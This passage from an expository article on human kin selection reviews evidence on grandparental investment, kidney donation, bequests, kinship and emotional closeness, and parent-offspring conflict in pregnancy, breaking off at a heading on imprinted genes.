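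Helle, Tanskanen and colleagues (2022), in *The interplay of grandparental investment*, used the same English and Welsh survey to test whether one grandparent's death changes how much the others help. Their model put the chance that the father's mother usually provided money or other help at 52 percent where the mother's mother was dead and 44 percent where she was alive. The father's father showed a similar difference, but the mother's parents helped no less when the father's parents were alive. The death of the mother's mother does not make the father's mother any surer that her son fathered the child, so this result points to need or access. The survey recorded no ages for dead grandparents, so the model could not adjust for age. This probably did not create the result, since families in which one grandmother has died tend to have older grandparents, who would be expected to help less.

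Access may also explain how grandparents respond to hardship. The first of the two Helle studies counted eight kinds of adversity, including illness, crime, a death in the family, poverty and the parents' separation. A child with none of these had an estimated 53 percent chance of usually receiving money or help from grandparents on either side. For a child with all eight, the estimate was 50 percent on the mother's side and 41 percent on the father's. Helle and colleagues suggest that paternal grandparents withdraw from children whose prospects have fallen. But the average child had experienced fewer than two of the eight, so the comparison is mostly extrapolation, and the difference between the two sides narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.066). Also, most children live with their mother after a separation, which reduces the father's parents' access to them whether or not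 those grandparents want to help. A later article, *Investment by maternal grandmother buffers children* (2024), reports that a maternal grandmother's help partly protects children from the effects of such adversity.

Mothers may also influence grandparents by telling them that a grandchild looks or behaves like them. In the Norwegian study, 14 grandparents remembered hearing such remarks only from their daughter, and four only from their son. Of those who had heard them from both, 13 said the daughter made them more often or more intensely, and two said the son did. Busch and colleagues think such remarks could encourage investment without any intent to deceive, though they did not show that grandparents who heard more of them invested more.

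Another explanation based on kin selection doesn't depend on doubt about paternity. Gretchen Perry and Martin Daly argued in 2017 that helping with a child also helps its mother, who can spend the time or money she saves on her other relatives. Suppose a day of babysitting is worth 1 unit to the grandchild and frees the mother to give 1 unit of help to her sister's child. The mother's mother is related to both children by 0.25, so she gains 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The father's mother is unrelated to the sister's child and gains only 0.25. The same babysitting is therefore worth twice as much to the mother's mother, even if every husband is the father of his wife's children. The difference disappears if the mother spends everything she saves on the children she has with her husband.

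*Grandparental co-residence and grandchild survival* (2023), a study of historical Finland, makes a similar point about the mother's health. Her husband's parents have less reason than her own parents to protect her from overwork, because they are not related to her and their son may have children with another woman if she dies. These arguments are plausible and can explain larger gaps than paternity uncertainty can, but testing them requires knowing what mothers do with the help they receive, which few surveys record.

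Maternal and paternal grandparents both provide more childcare when they have more time. Tanskanen, Danielsbacka and colleagues (2021), in *Does Transition to Retirement Promote Grandchild Care?*, followed nearly 15,000 people in 15 European countries and compared each person's childcare before and after retirement. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (almost daily), care rose by 0.31 among people who had grandchildren only through daughters and by 0.26 among those who had them only through sons. The difference between these increases could easily be due to chance.

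### Surer grandchildren, X chromosomes and residence

Simon Laham and colleagues proposed in 2005 that a grandparent's other grandchildren explain why the mother's father does more for a grandchild than the father's mother. A grandmother can be certain that she is related to her daughter's children but not her son's, so if she has both, she should favor her daughter's. A grandfather cannot be certain that he is related to any grandchild, but he can be most confident about his daughter's children. The father's mother should therefore do less than the mother's father only if she also has grandchildren through a daughter. Danielsbacka and colleagues (2011) found this pattern in a European survey of people aged 50 and over, and also found that grandparents with both kinds of grandchildren looked after their daughters' children more. The result fits the paternity explanation, but it would also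 appear if daughters ask their parents for more help than sons do.

The same idea finds little support in a historical test. Chapman, Lahdenperä and colleagues (2021), in *Offspring fertility and grandchild survival enhanced by maternal grandmothers*, studied 5,815 children born in eight rural Finnish parishes between 1731 and 1890. Children aged two to five were more likely to survive if their mother's mother was alive, but a living father's mother made no clear difference. If she had been neglecting them for her daughters' children, whose relatedness to her was more certain, children whose father's mother had grandchildren only through sons should have done better. Instead, the larger estimated benefit, which was not statistically reliable, was for children whose father's mother also had grandchildren through a daughter.

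This population also poses a problem for the paternity explanation itself. The Lutheran Church forbade divorce and punished adultery, which gave husbands little reason to doubt that their wives' children were theirs.

Some researchers have tried to explain differences in grandmothers' investment by the X chromosome, which a man inherits from his mother and passes to his daughters but not his sons. A given gene on a paternal grandmother's X chromosome has a one-half chance of being passed to a granddaughter and no chance of being passed to a grandson. For a maternal grandmother, the chance is one-quarter for a grandchild of either sex. The theory therefore predicts that paternal grandmothers will prefer granddaughters. But averaged over both sexes, the chance is one-quarter for both grandmothers, so the X chromosome cannot explain why paternal grandmothers invest less overall. Chapman and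 colleagues report that earlier work on the Finnish population did not support this explanation either.

Alexander Pashos (2000) found the usual bias towards the mother's side in Germany and urban Greece, but in rural Greece grandparents on the father's side cared more for their grandchildren. Wives there moved to their husbands' villages, which apparently favoured the father's side. Custom also made the father's family responsible for his children, so the effects of living nearby and of obligation are hard to separate, but either could outweigh any effect of doubtful paternity.

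Living close does not always help, though. In the Finnish parishes, the father's mother often lived in the same house as the child, yet the child's survival depended on whether the mother's mother was alive. Beverly Strassmann and Wendy Garrard (2011), who combined 17 studies of patrilineal populations, found a similar pattern and suggested that grandparents who live with their grandchildren also compete with them for food. If so, some of the maternal advantage in child survival comes from competition with the father's parents rather than from greater devotion by the mother's parents. Chapman and colleagues doubt that this applies in Finland, because the father's mother there seemed to have no effect, whereas competition should have made her harmful.

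### Step-grandparents

The link between grandparents' care and relatedness is clearer when grandparents are compared with people who hold the same position but are not related to the child. In *Predictors of Grandparental Investment Decisions in Contemporary Europe*, Coall, Hilbrand and Hertwig (2014) examined 22,967 pairs of a grandparent and an adult child in 11 countries. In 2,257 pairs the adult child was not the grandparent's own, and was presumably a stepchild in most cases and perhaps an adopted child in some.

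| How often they looked after grandchildren without the parents | Biological grandparents | Non-biological grandparents |
|---|---|---|
| Almost daily | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| Almost weekly | 15.5% | 11.4% |
| Almost monthly | 10.6% | 12.9% |
| Less often | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Never | 50.1% | 52.0% |

After adjustment for age, health, distance, family size and other differences, biological grandparents had about 1.5 times the odds of non-biological grandparents of giving almost daily care rather than none. The odds ratio for weekly care was similar. Biological grandparents were also more likely to give no care at all after these adjustments, which relatedness cannot explain. Coall and colleagues suggest that they may quarrel more with the parents or help in ways the survey did not measure.

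The same analysis gives a further reason to doubt the paternity explanation. Being a grandparent through a daughter rather than a son raised the odds of almost daily care by 54 percent, about as much as being a biological grandparent did (51 percent). At *p* = 0.99, being related through a daughter changes expected relatedness by about 1 percent, while being a biological grandparent changes it from 0 to about 0.25. If relatedness caused both effects, the effect of being a biological grandparent should be far larger. Both estimates are imprecise, but something other than expected relatedness must produce most of the difference between the two sides of the family.

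The German study tested whether step-grandparents do less only because they have known the parent for less time. It compared 4,238 grandparents with 486 step-grandparents, all partners of the parent's own mother or father. Step-grandparents gave less money and less childcare, and were more likely than not to give no childcare. Step-grandparents who had lived with the parent for more of the parent's childhood did not clearly give more, whereas separated biological grandparents who had done so did. Pettay and colleagues conclude that step-grandparents help mainly to please their partners, which is also how the mating-effort account explains stepfathers' help.

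But only 101 of the 486 had lived with the parent during childhood, so the study could have missed a moderate effect of familiarity, and it did not measure anyone's wish to please a partner. It also found no difference between maternal and paternal step-grandparents. If women's kin-keeping explained the whole maternal advantage, a mother's stepfather should benefit from her visits to her mother, though the sample might be too small to show this.

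### Grandmothers and long life after menopause

Women usually become infertile by about 50, and many then live for decades, much longer after their last birth than other great apes do. Selection should not favour survival that adds nothing to reproduction. Kristen Hawkes and colleagues (1998) proposed that it favoured long life because older women fed their grandchildren. They drew on the Hadza foragers of Tanzania, whose older women dig tubers that small children cannot dig. A grandmother who feeds a weaned child allows her daughter to have the next baby sooner, so genes that keep women vigorous after their fertile years can spread through the additional grandchildren. The hypothesis explains why women live so long, and it assumes that fertility ends at roughly the same age as it did in our ape ancestors.

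By Hamilton's rule, an extra grandchild is worth half as much as an extra child, so selection would favour a fertile woman who stops having children only if stopping adds more than two grandchildren for each child she gives up. A woman who is already infertile gives up no births, so selection favours almost any help she gives that outweighs the food she eats.

Mirkka Lahdenperä and colleagues (2004) tested the prediction in Finnish and Canadian records from before modern medicine. Women gained about two extra grandchildren for every ten years they lived past 50, which by this arithmetic equals one more child of their own. However, healthy or well-fed families would have had both long-lived grandmothers and many grandchildren, so grandmothers' help may not explain the whole gain.

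Rebecca Sear and Ruth Mace (2008) reviewed 45 studies of whether children were more likely to survive when particular relatives were alive. Mothers' mothers usually improved survival, while the effects of fathers' mothers varied more, so the review supports the hypothesis better for mothers' mothers than for grandmothers in general. Surprisingly, only about a third of the studies found any benefit from fathers.

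The 2021 Finnish study found both benefits the hypothesis requires. Women whose mothers were alive had their next child sooner, especially when they were young and had few children. Children aged two to five whose mother's mother was their only living grandmother had 1.43 times the odds of surviving each year as children with no living grandmother (95 percent confidence interval 1.11 to 1.84). About one in ten children who reached two died before five, so the difference is roughly three fewer deaths per hundred children who reached two.

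The study found no such effect before age two, when children depended on breast milk, or after five, when few died. For the father's mother, the odds ratio was 1.12, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.45. That overlaps a good deal with the interval for the mother's mother, so reporting "an effect" for one and "no effect" for the other may exaggerate the difference between them. The parish registers record only whether a grandmother was alive and in the same parish, not what she did.

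Chapman and colleagues cautiously conclude that if only one side of the family usually benefits, selection for long life after menopause may have been weaker than its proponents thought. In their population, a grandmother and grandchild were on average both alive for less than ten years, which limited how much help she could give. The mother's side isn't always the more helpful one. In rural Gambia, the presence of a woman's mother-in-law, rather than her own mother, is associated with more births. Among the matrilineal Chewa of Malawi, Sear (2008) found that children were, if anything, more likely to die when their mother's mother was alive, perhaps because relatives on that side compete for the same land.

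*Demography of grandmothering* (2025), a study of Agta foragers in the Philippines, notes that the evidence does not consistently link grandmothers to better outcomes for mothers or children. Grandmothers help often enough and in enough places for the grandmother hypothesis to remain plausible, but their help depends on who lives with whom and what they can share.

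## Rescue, organ donation, money and wills

All four grandparents have the same nominal relatedness to a grandchild, so comparing them cannot show whether help declines with relatedness. Testing that requires a wider range of kin, from children and siblings (*r* = 0.5) through nieces and nephews (0.25) to cousins (0.125). Researchers have looked for this decline in imagined emergencies, a painful exercise, disasters, kidney donation, gifts of money and wills, and have mostly found it, though spouses, who are usually unrelated, are an exception. Closer relatives also differ from distant ones in many ways besides genetic relatedness.

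### Imagined rescues and favours

Burnstein, Crandall and Kitayama (1994), in *Some neo-Darwinian decision rules for altruism*, asked people whom they would help in hypothetical situations. The participants included students in the United States and Japan, according to the textbook chapter *Understanding Altruism*. In one scenario, participants had time to save only one of several people asleep in a burning house. In another, they could run an errand for only one person.

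When a life was at stake, people favoured their closer relatives. They also tended to save whoever was younger, healthier or richer, and preferred premenopausal women to postmenopausal women. For everyday favours, they gave less weight to kinship and preferred to help the very young and the very old over those in between, the sick over the healthy, and the poor over the wealthy.

The reversals make sense if people respond to something like *B* in Hamilton's rule, the benefit to the recipient. Saving a life preserves the person's future reproduction, which is greater for someone young and healthy. Running an errand does the most good for someone who cannot easily do it alone. In Burnstein and colleagues' study, participants who imagined living through a famine with high infant mortality favoured older children over infants, who would probably die anyway.

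It is harder to explain why kinship should matter less for small favours. When the cost is close to zero, *rB* exceeds *C* for almost any relative, so selection hardly penalises helping a cousin. But if someone can help only one of two people, at the same cost, selection should favour helping the one with the larger *rB*, however small the favour. Reciprocity probably explains the difference, since a friend can return an errand but cannot repay a rescuer who dies.

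Ordinary morality predicts some of the same choices. In the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey about accidents involving self-driving cars, Awad and colleagues (2018) found that people in most countries preferred to spare younger strangers, so a preference for the young may have nothing to do with kinship. The preference for rescuing the wealthy is harder to explain as a norm, because few people would defend it. All of these choices were hypothetical, so respondents risked nothing by making them.

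### Pain for a relative's reward

In *Kinship and altruism*, Madsen, Tunney and colleagues (2007) had participants endure real pain by sitting against a wall, as if on a chair, for as long as they could. The position becomes steadily more painful, and much more so after about 100 seconds. Dunbar and his colleagues concluded from this experiment that humans behave so as to maximise inclusive fitness.

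In the first experiment, 11 male and 13 female Oxford students did this on successive days for four recipients: themselves, a parent or sibling, a relative with *r* = 0.25 and a cousin. The recipient got 40 pence for every 20 seconds. The researchers drew the recipient at random from the student's own list, named the person before the trial and posted a cheque with a note explaining it. Recipients were aged 16 to 45 and did not live with the student. The students learned how long they had lasted only after each trial.

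Students held the position longest for themselves, and longer for a parent or sibling than for an aunt, uncle, niece, nephew or grandparent. The second difference is weak, because it was significant on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, but would have narrowly missed significance on an ordinary two-tailed test. Times for this second group of relatives did not differ overall from times for cousins, and men lasted longer for cousins.

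The researchers recognised that students might have produced the trend by favouring themselves and treating everyone else alike. A second experiment, with 40 London students and 70 pence per 20 seconds, added a best friend and a children's charity as recipients. The trend appeared again even though these students did not last reliably longer for themselves than for parents and siblings, so selfishness alone does not produce it. A third experiment, among Zulu people in South Africa, used a tripwire and a stopwatch because there was no electricity. Madsen and colleagues concluded that people in both cultures bore more pain for closer kin, but that effort did not rise in a straight line with relatedness.

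The students endured real pain for small sums. In the first experiment, ten more seconds earned a relative 20 pence, so the students can hardly have been weighing their pain against the good the money would do. They were more likely expressing how much the person mattered to them. Still, the design shows that people act on the gradient as well as describe it, which studies of imagined rescues cannot show.

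### Fires, famine and evacuation

In August 1973 a fire at Summerland, a leisure centre on the Isle of Man, killed 50 people. The psychologist Jonathan Sime (1983) analysed survivors' statements to the police. He found that people moved towards familiar places and people rather than simply running for the nearest exit, and that families were more likely than groups of friends to leave together. Many parents whose children were playing elsewhere in the building went to look for them against the flow of the crowd.

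Searching a burning building is among the most dangerous ways to help someone. But the families included small children, while the friends were mostly adults who could look after themselves, so the groups differed in need as well as relatedness. Sime also had no statements from people who died searching, who may have behaved differently from those who got out.

Snow trapped the Donner Party, a group of 87 migrants to California, in the Sierra Nevada in the winter of 1846–47, and about 40 of them died. The anthropologist Donald Grayson found that people travelling in large families were more likely to survive, while most of the young men travelling without relatives died. Relatives may have shared food and nursed one another. But men died at nearly twice the rate of women, and Grayson pointed to other causes, including men's smaller fat reserves and their heavy work. The men without families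 were mostly hired hands, who did the hardest work.

McCullough and Barton (1991) reported a similar advantage for colonists at Plymouth, Massachusetts, who had relatives with them in the first winter of 1620–21, when about half the colony died. Both cases suggest that having kin nearby helps in a crisis, but they don't show that people gave more help to closer relatives, because nobody recorded who fed whom. One of the best-known acts of devotion in the Donner camp was towards a husband, who was not a genetic relative. Tamsen Donner sent her daughters away with rescuers but stayed with her dying husband until his death, and she died soon after.

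Studies of evacuation consistently find that families matter, but they provide little evidence on degrees of kinship. Drabek and Boggs (1968) studied families who fled a flood in Denver and found that they usually left together and often went to relatives' homes. John Drury and colleagues (2009) collected accounts from survivors of the 2005 London transport bombings. Most had been travelling alone, yet people on the wrecked trains stayed to comfort and bandage strangers. Kinship is evidently not necessary for people to help at personal risk, although a parent with a child in the next carriage would probably have gone to the child first.

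### Living kidney donors

Donating a kidney requires major surgery, with some weeks of recovery and a small risk of death. Fellner and Marshall (1981) reported that 86 percent of parents were willing to donate to a child, 67 percent of adult children to a parent, and 50 percent of people to a sibling. Relatedness is 0.5 in all three cases. Parents' greater willingness fits inclusive fitness theory, since a child has more reproduction ahead. The greater willingness to donate to a parent than to a sibling is the opposite of what the theory predicts, because a sibling can usually expect more future children than an ageing parent.

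In the late 1980s, more than nine in ten living kidney donors in the American registry were blood relatives of the recipient. This is weaker evidence that donors prefer kin than it once seemed, because doctors preferred relatives for medical reasons and transplant centres often turned unrelated volunteers away. A full sibling has a one-in-four chance of inheriting the same set of the main genes that govern rejection as the recipient.

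Better drugs against rejection weakened that reason. Terasaki and colleagues (1995) found that 85 percent of kidneys from spouses were still working after three years, compared with 82 percent of those from parents and 70 percent of those from people who had died. Hospitals then accepted many more unrelated donors. In 2023, about 6,300 people in the United States gave a kidney, and well under half of them were blood relatives of the recipient. More than one in ten were the recipient's husband, wife or partner, many were friends, and a few hundred gave to someone they did not know.

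The registry's count of spousal donors leaves out some people who donate to help a husband or wife. In a paired exchange, a woman whose kidney is incompatible with her husband gives it to another patient, whose own donor gives a kidney to the husband. The registry records her under paired donation, not as a spouse.

These numbers are a poor guide to preferences because they do not show how many people of each kind could have donated. A patient has at most one spouse but may have several siblings and many friends, so spouses must be far more likely to donate than friends, and may well be as likely as siblings. Kin selection does not claim that people help only kin, so a spouse's willingness to donate does not contradict it. A husband who depends on his wife's income and care, and has children with her, has reasons to keep her alive that do not involve *r*.

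Hamilton's rule does not predict the size of the effect here either. Kidney donation surgery killed about 3 donors in every 10,000 in the 1990s and 2000s, and less than 1 in 10,000 in the following decade. Suppose a kidney is worth a tenth of a life to the recipient. For a first cousin, *rB* is 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.0125, about 40 times the older risk of death. Even allowing for pain, lost work and some later risk to health, the rule would favour donating to many distant relatives, yet cousins rarely donate. Selection never shaped a response to kidney surgery, so people rely on fear, affection and a sense of duty. Those feelings also lead adult children to donate to parents who will have no more children, even though *B* is then about zero unless the parents help raise grandchildren.

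### Cherlin on money given to relatives

Most earlier evidence on graded helping came from students, small surveys or hypothetical questions. Cherlin (2023), in *Evolutionary Influences on Assistance to Kin*, used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which has followed about 5,000 American families and their descendants since 1968. In most of its surveys between 1985 and 2019, interviewers asked whether respondents had given money in the previous year to help support anyone living elsewhere, and how the recipients were related to them or their spouses.

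Cherlin thinks help for children is a poor test of the theory. Americans believe strongly that parents should support their children, and parents may expect help in return when they are old, so sociologists and evolutionary biologists would both predict this help. He prefers to look at collateral relatives, who share an ancestor but do not descend from one another, such as siblings, nieces and cousins. People have more choice about whether to help these relatives, so any inherited preference should be easier to see.

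Almost any theory predicts that people who grew up together will help each other, so siblings are not the best test among collateral kin. Cherlin therefore gave most weight to comparing nieces and nephews with cousins. Hamilton's rule predicts more help for nieces and nephews, and Cherlin could find no social scientific work that had remarked on the difference.

He followed up to 37,925 people, half of them for at least eight years. The long follow-up matters because gifts to distant relatives are rare in any one year. About a third had ever given money to children living elsewhere, and 18 percent had given to parents. He left out households that paid child support, because those payments are mostly compulsory. The table gives his counts for collateral relatives and approximate percentages calculated from them. The last column gives the number of such relatives a person would have if women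 had two children on average, with random variation.

| Relative | Estimated *r* in the sample | People who ever gave | Share | Expected number of such relatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings | 0.43–0.47 | 2,907 | about 8% | 2 |
| Nieces and nephews | 0.21–0.23 | 836 | about 2% | 4 |
| Cousins | 0.125 or less | 320 | just under 1% | 8 |

The estimates of *r* are lower than the textbook values because the survey counted half-siblings and stepsiblings as siblings. It also counted a spouse's relatives, who are unrelated to the respondent, though the money usually came from the couple together.

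As predicted, siblings received the largest share of help, followed by nieces and nephews, then cousins. This order is more striking because people have more cousins than nieces and nephews, and more nieces and nephews than siblings, so cousins should have received help most often if people gave without regard to relatedness. Dividing each share by the expected number of relatives gives a ratio of roughly 36 to 5 to 1 for each sibling, niece or nephew, and cousin. Cherlin says that with *B* and *C* held constant, help should follow the 4 to 2 to 1 ratio of relatedness. Hamilton's rule does not imply this, because the best division depends on how quickly returns diminish, so the steeper ratio is not a problem for the theory.

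The ordering held in every check Cherlin made. He adjusted for people's characteristics, kept only members and descendants of the original families, looked only at women who headed their own households, and examined black, Hispanic and white respondents separately. Black respondents gave to each of the three kinds of collateral relative more often than Hispanic or white respondents did. Cherlin attributes this difference to social structure and culture, since the theory does not predict it.

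Cherlin argues that evolutionary influences matter, but not that they matter as much as culture, which is a weaker claim than his title might suggest. He also says that a correlational study cannot establish causation. The survey did not record how much people gave, how often, how far away the relative lived or whether the relative gave anything back. It also left out babysitting, lifts and other practical help.

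The comparison of nieces with cousins is less decisive than he suggests. A niece is the child of somebody the giver grew up with, so an uncle may pay her rent to help his sister. She is also usually a generation younger than the giver, and young adults need money more often than middle-aged people. A cousin is usually about the giver's age and connected only through parents who may be dead. Comparing nieces with aunts, who are equally related to the giver but a generation older, would help separate relatedness from need, but Cherlin did not report that comparison.

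Cherlin also makes an argument he calls tentative, that genetic influences on family life become more visible as people gain freedom to choose. He compares this to women's education, where genetic scores predicted schooling more accurately for American women born in the 1950s than for those born in the 1930s, whom discrimination had held back. The analogy is imperfect, because those scores concern genetic differences between people, whereas a preference for kin is supposed to be common to nearly everyone. And since Cherlin pooled the surveys from all the years, his results do not show whether the gradient grew steeper as customs loosened.

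### Wills

A will records a real decision about a large sum, and the testator cannot expect the heirs to repay it. Smith, Kish and Crawford (1987) examined 1,000 wills from the Vancouver area and calculated what share of the estates went to each kind of beneficiary.

| Beneficiary | *r* | Share of estate |
|---|---|---|
| Spouse | about 0 | 36.9% |
| Children | 0.5 | 38.6% |
| Siblings | 0.5 | 7.9% |
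| Nieces and nephews | 0.25 | 5.1% |
| Grandchildren | 0.25 | 3.2% |
| Cousins | 0.125 | 0.6% |
| Other people and organisations | about 0 | 7.7% |

Madsen and colleagues describe these shares as broadly proportional to relatedness, which is true only if one groups the relatives by *r* and leaves out spouses. Relatives with *r* = 0.5 together received 46.5 percent, those with 0.25 received 8.3 percent and cousins received 0.6 percent. But children received nearly five times as much as siblings, who are equally related to the testator. Age probably explains much of this, because the siblings of someone who dies old are usually old too, and money does little to help them reproduce. The shares also depend on which living relatives each testator had.

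Judge and Hrdy (1992) studied estates in Sacramento, California, from 1890 to 1984 and also found that most wealth went to spouses and children. Webster and colleagues cite several other analyses of wills that found a similar gradient, and experiments in which people divided a sum of money as if writing a will.

Large bequests to spouses need an explanation other than relatedness. A widow who has had all her children with the dead man is likely to pass on what she does not spend to those same children, so leaving her the estate secures her a home and takes little from his descendants. If this reasoning is right, people should be warier of leaving money to a spouse who might have children with somebody else. Judge and Hrdy found that husbands tended to leave nearly everything to their wives, while wives more often left something directly to their children. This fits the prediction, because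 an older widower can still father children with a new wife, while an older widow cannot have more children. But wives also outlive husbands more often and have had less money of their own, and the law in many places guarantees a spouse a share. Love for a long-term partner would also lead people to make such bequests, without any calculation about descendants.

Parents usually divide what remains equally among their children. Wilhelm (1996) examined the estates of wealthy Americans and found that more than two-thirds of those with two or more children divided the money exactly equally. Equal relatedness does not explain this, because children can differ in how much they would benefit from the same bequest. Suppose one child already has $100,000 and another $300,000, and the parent has $200,000 to leave. If benefit grows as the logarithm of wealth, the parent maximises the children's total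 benefit by leaving it all to the poorer child, so that both have $300,000. Selection should favour an equal split only where the children's circumstances are also about equal.

Parents do seem to respond to their children's needs while they are alive. McGarry and Schoeni (1995) found that American parents gave more money to their poorer children. A will differs because the children see it and compare their shares. Many parents think an unequal will shows whom they loved, and want to prevent a quarrel after their death. The custom of equal division also varies by time and place. Many European landowners once left the whole estate to the eldest son.

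Parents divide their estates unequally more often than economists used to think, partly because of relatedness. *Unequal Bequests*, by Francesconi, Pollak and Tabasso, used a long-running survey of older Americans and found that about a third of parents with wills planned unequal bequests. These plans were concentrated in families with stepchildren and in families where a parent had lost contact with a genetic child, often from an earlier marriage. Contact between parents and children reduced or removed the inequality. Stepchildren therefore tend to receive less, as kin selection predicts, but a genetic child whom the parent never sees may also receive less, and a stepchild who has stayed close may be treated equally. When a parent dies without a will, the law in most American states gives stepchildren nothing.

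### Closeness, distance and custom

In all of these studies, relatedness could predict help without having any influence of its own, because people are usually most attached to their closest kin, live nearest to them and owe them most by custom. A brother may give his sister money because he likes her, sees her weekly and would be ashamed to refuse.

Emotional closeness differs from the other problems because it may be how kin selection works. If selection made people help relatives by making them fond of relatives, controlling for closeness removes part of what the theory predicts. Kin selection could still be true even if closeness explained all of the preference for helping kin. But that finding would show that people do not respond to kinship separately from affection, which matters for whether they value relatedness itself.

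Korchmaros and Kenny (2001), in *Emotional Closeness as a Mediator of the Effect of Genetic Relatedness*, asked college students which family members they would be most likely to give life-saving help. Closeness explained only part of the effect of relatedness. Dunbar's group calls the remainder a "kinship premium". In a questionnaire, 111 people reported more willingness to help relatives than their closeness to them would predict.

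Pollet, Roberts and Dunbar (2013), in *Going That Extra Mile*, looked for the premium in actual behaviour by testing whether people put up with longer journeys to keep seeing closer kin. They asked 355 German and Dutch people to list all their living relatives, 4,867 in total, and to report how long it took to reach each one, when they had last met, and how close they felt on a ten-point scale. The table compares parents, children and full siblings with more distant relatives, and gives the percentage of comparisons in which people travelled further to see the closer one.

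| Compared with relatives of | To meet weekly | To meet monthly |
|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.25 | 82% | 75% |
| *r* = 0.125 | 88% | 82% |
| *r* = 0.031 | 92% | 89% |

When Pollet and colleagues controlled for closeness, most differences among the more distant relatives disappeared. For weekly visits, aunts, cousins and second cousins were then much alike, but for monthly visits, relatives with *r* = 0.25 were still ahead of those with *r* = 0.125. Parents, children and siblings remained ahead of everyone else.

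This pattern could reflect extra investment in the nearest kin only, but it would also appear if people felt a duty to visit their parents, or went home because their parents fed them. Many of the participants were young, with a mean age of 29. Most had also grown up with their parents and siblings, and the study excluded step-relatives and adoptive relatives. Including them might have separated the effect of a shared childhood from that of genes.

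Every study of this kind also measures closeness imperfectly, for example with a single score out of ten. Controlling for a rough measure removes only part of the effect of closeness, and some of the rest is then wrongly attributed to relatedness. Suppose that help depends entirely on how close people really feel, that real closeness correlates 0.6 with relatedness, and that 70 percent of the variation in the scores reflects real closeness. Relatedness would then appear to have a standardised effect of 0.24 after controlling for the scores, although by assumption it has none. A kinship premium is good evidence only if it is well above what this kind of measurement error could produce.

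In *Closeness is Enough for Friends, but Not Mates or Kin*, Hackman, Danvers and Hruschka (2015) asked 284 people in the United States and 63 in India how much of an imaginary $75 they would give up for various people. After controlling for closeness, people gave up an extra $9.70 for genetic relatives and an extra $8.30 for partners, and the two countries did not differ reliably. Closeness largely explained giving to friends. Since partners are unrelated, something other than relatedness can evidently produce a premium of about the same size, perhaps a sense of obligation or the fact that couples share money. Hackman and colleagues conclude that people use specific information about kinship and pair bonds, but their results also fit a general rule that family comes first.

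Custom affects whom people help. In three studies by Wu, Cross and colleagues (2016, *Choosing Your Mother or Your Spouse*), people in Taiwan were more likely than European Americans to help their mother instead of their spouse, in both life-or-death and everyday situations. Mothers and their children are related by 0.5 in both groups, so the difference must come from what people learn about duty to parents. From a study of two Tamil villages in South India, Power and Ready (2019, *Cooperation beyond consanguinity*) argue that cultural ways of reckoning kinship may matter most when people decide which relatives to ask for help. McNamara and Henrich (2016), who worked in Fiji, note that kinship norms can unite or divide whole classes of relatives regardless of genetic ties.

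The best way around these problems is to compare people in the same family position whose relatedness differs. Bressan, Colarelli and Cavalieri (2009) did this with full, half and stepsiblings in *Biologically Costly Altruism Depends on Emotional Closeness*. When the help was small enough for the sibling to repay, emotional closeness was the strongest predictor of helping. When the help required a large sacrifice, it still depended on closeness among stepsiblings but not among half or full siblings. People would apparently risk a lot for a brother they do not particularly like, but for a stepsibling only if they were fond of them. The help requiring the largest sacrifice was presumably hypothetical. Full siblings have also usually lived together longer than stepsiblings, so a shared childhood could explain some of this difference.

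## Conflict between parents and children and among siblings

Kin selection predicts both that family members should care for each other and where that care should stop. In *Parent-Offspring Conflict*, Trivers (1974) used relatedness to derive these limits and to explain why half-siblings should come into conflict more readily than full siblings. The claim that people love their families does not by itself predict either, so family conflict is also evidence about the theory.

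### Trivers's model

A mother is equally related to all her children, so selection favours her moving food from one child to another whenever the recipient's gain, *B*, exceeds the other child's loss, *C*. Selection favours a child giving up the food to a full sibling only if *B* is more than 2*C*, because the sibling's gain counts half as much as the child's own loss. A half-sibling's gain counts a quarter as much, so *B* must be more than 4*C*.

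Suppose that giving up some food would lower an older boy's chance of reaching adulthood by 0.05. The table shows whether selection favours the transfer from the mother's point of view and from the boy's.

| Gain in the younger child's chance | Mother | Older boy, if a full sibling | Older boy, if a half-sibling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | against | against | against |
| 0.08 | for | against | against |
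| 0.15 | for | for | against |
| 0.25 | for | for | for |

Mother and son are in conflict when the gain is between 0.05 and 0.10 if the children are full siblings, and between 0.05 and 0.20 if they are half-siblings. The younger child's interests also differ from the mother's. Its own gain counts in full and a full sibling's loss counts half, so selection favours taking the food whenever the gain is above 0.025. That includes the gain of 0.03 in the first row, where the mother should refuse to give it the food.

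Richard Alexander argued in the same year that parents must win, because a greedy child would grow up to have greedy children. But when a gene for taking more is rare, the child who carries it gets the extra food, and about half of the full siblings who lose that food do not carry the gene. The gene can therefore spread, even though mothers raise fewer children once nearly every child has it.

Trivers's inequalities identify where the interests of parents and offspring diverge, but they don't predict how the conflict will play out. They are compatible with a toddler who screams, one who obeys, or a settled compromise. Godfray (1995), in *Evolutionary theory of parent-offspring conflict*, reported widespread dissatisfaction that the theory had produced few testable predictions, and considered newer models of how such conflicts are resolved more promising. The most useful evidence comes from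 cases where the theory predicts in which direction each party should push.

### Blood sugar and blood pressure in pregnancy

Biologists have worked out parent-offspring conflict in most detail for pregnancy. Haig (1993) argued in *Genetic conflicts in human pregnancy* that selection on genes in the fetus favours drawing more nutrients from the mother than is best for her total number of surviving children, while selection on her genes favours limiting the flow.

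Blood sugar is one example. The placenta, which grows mostly from the embryo's cells, releases hormones into the mother's blood that make her less sensitive to insulin. Sugar then stays in her blood longer after a meal, and more of it reaches the fetus. Her body responds by making more insulin. On Haig's account, gestational diabetes develops in women who cannot make enough insulin.

Blood pressure works similarly. Early in pregnancy, cells from the placenta invade the arteries that supply it and replace their muscle, so the mother can no longer narrow them. Anything that constricts the rest of her circulation then sends more blood to the placenta. Haig interpreted pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition marked by high blood pressure, as an extreme form of this process that occurs when the fetus is poorly nourished. Ten years later, Ananth Karumanchi's research group found that in pre-eclampsia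 the placenta releases too much of a protein called sFlt-1, which damages the mother's blood vessels. This fits Haig's mechanism, but a diseased placenta might also release the protein without benefiting mother or fetus, and severe pre-eclampsia often harms the fetus.

The placenta releases more human placental lactogen into the mother's blood than any other protein hormone, yet babies who lack the genes for it have been born without complications. Conflict could explain this if fetuses have evolved to produce more and more of the hormone while mothers have evolved to respond weakly to it. The New York Times (2006) compared Haig's idea to a tug of war in which both sides pull hard and the rope barely moves. Alternatively, several hormones may do the same job, so that losing one has little effect.

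### Imprinted genes

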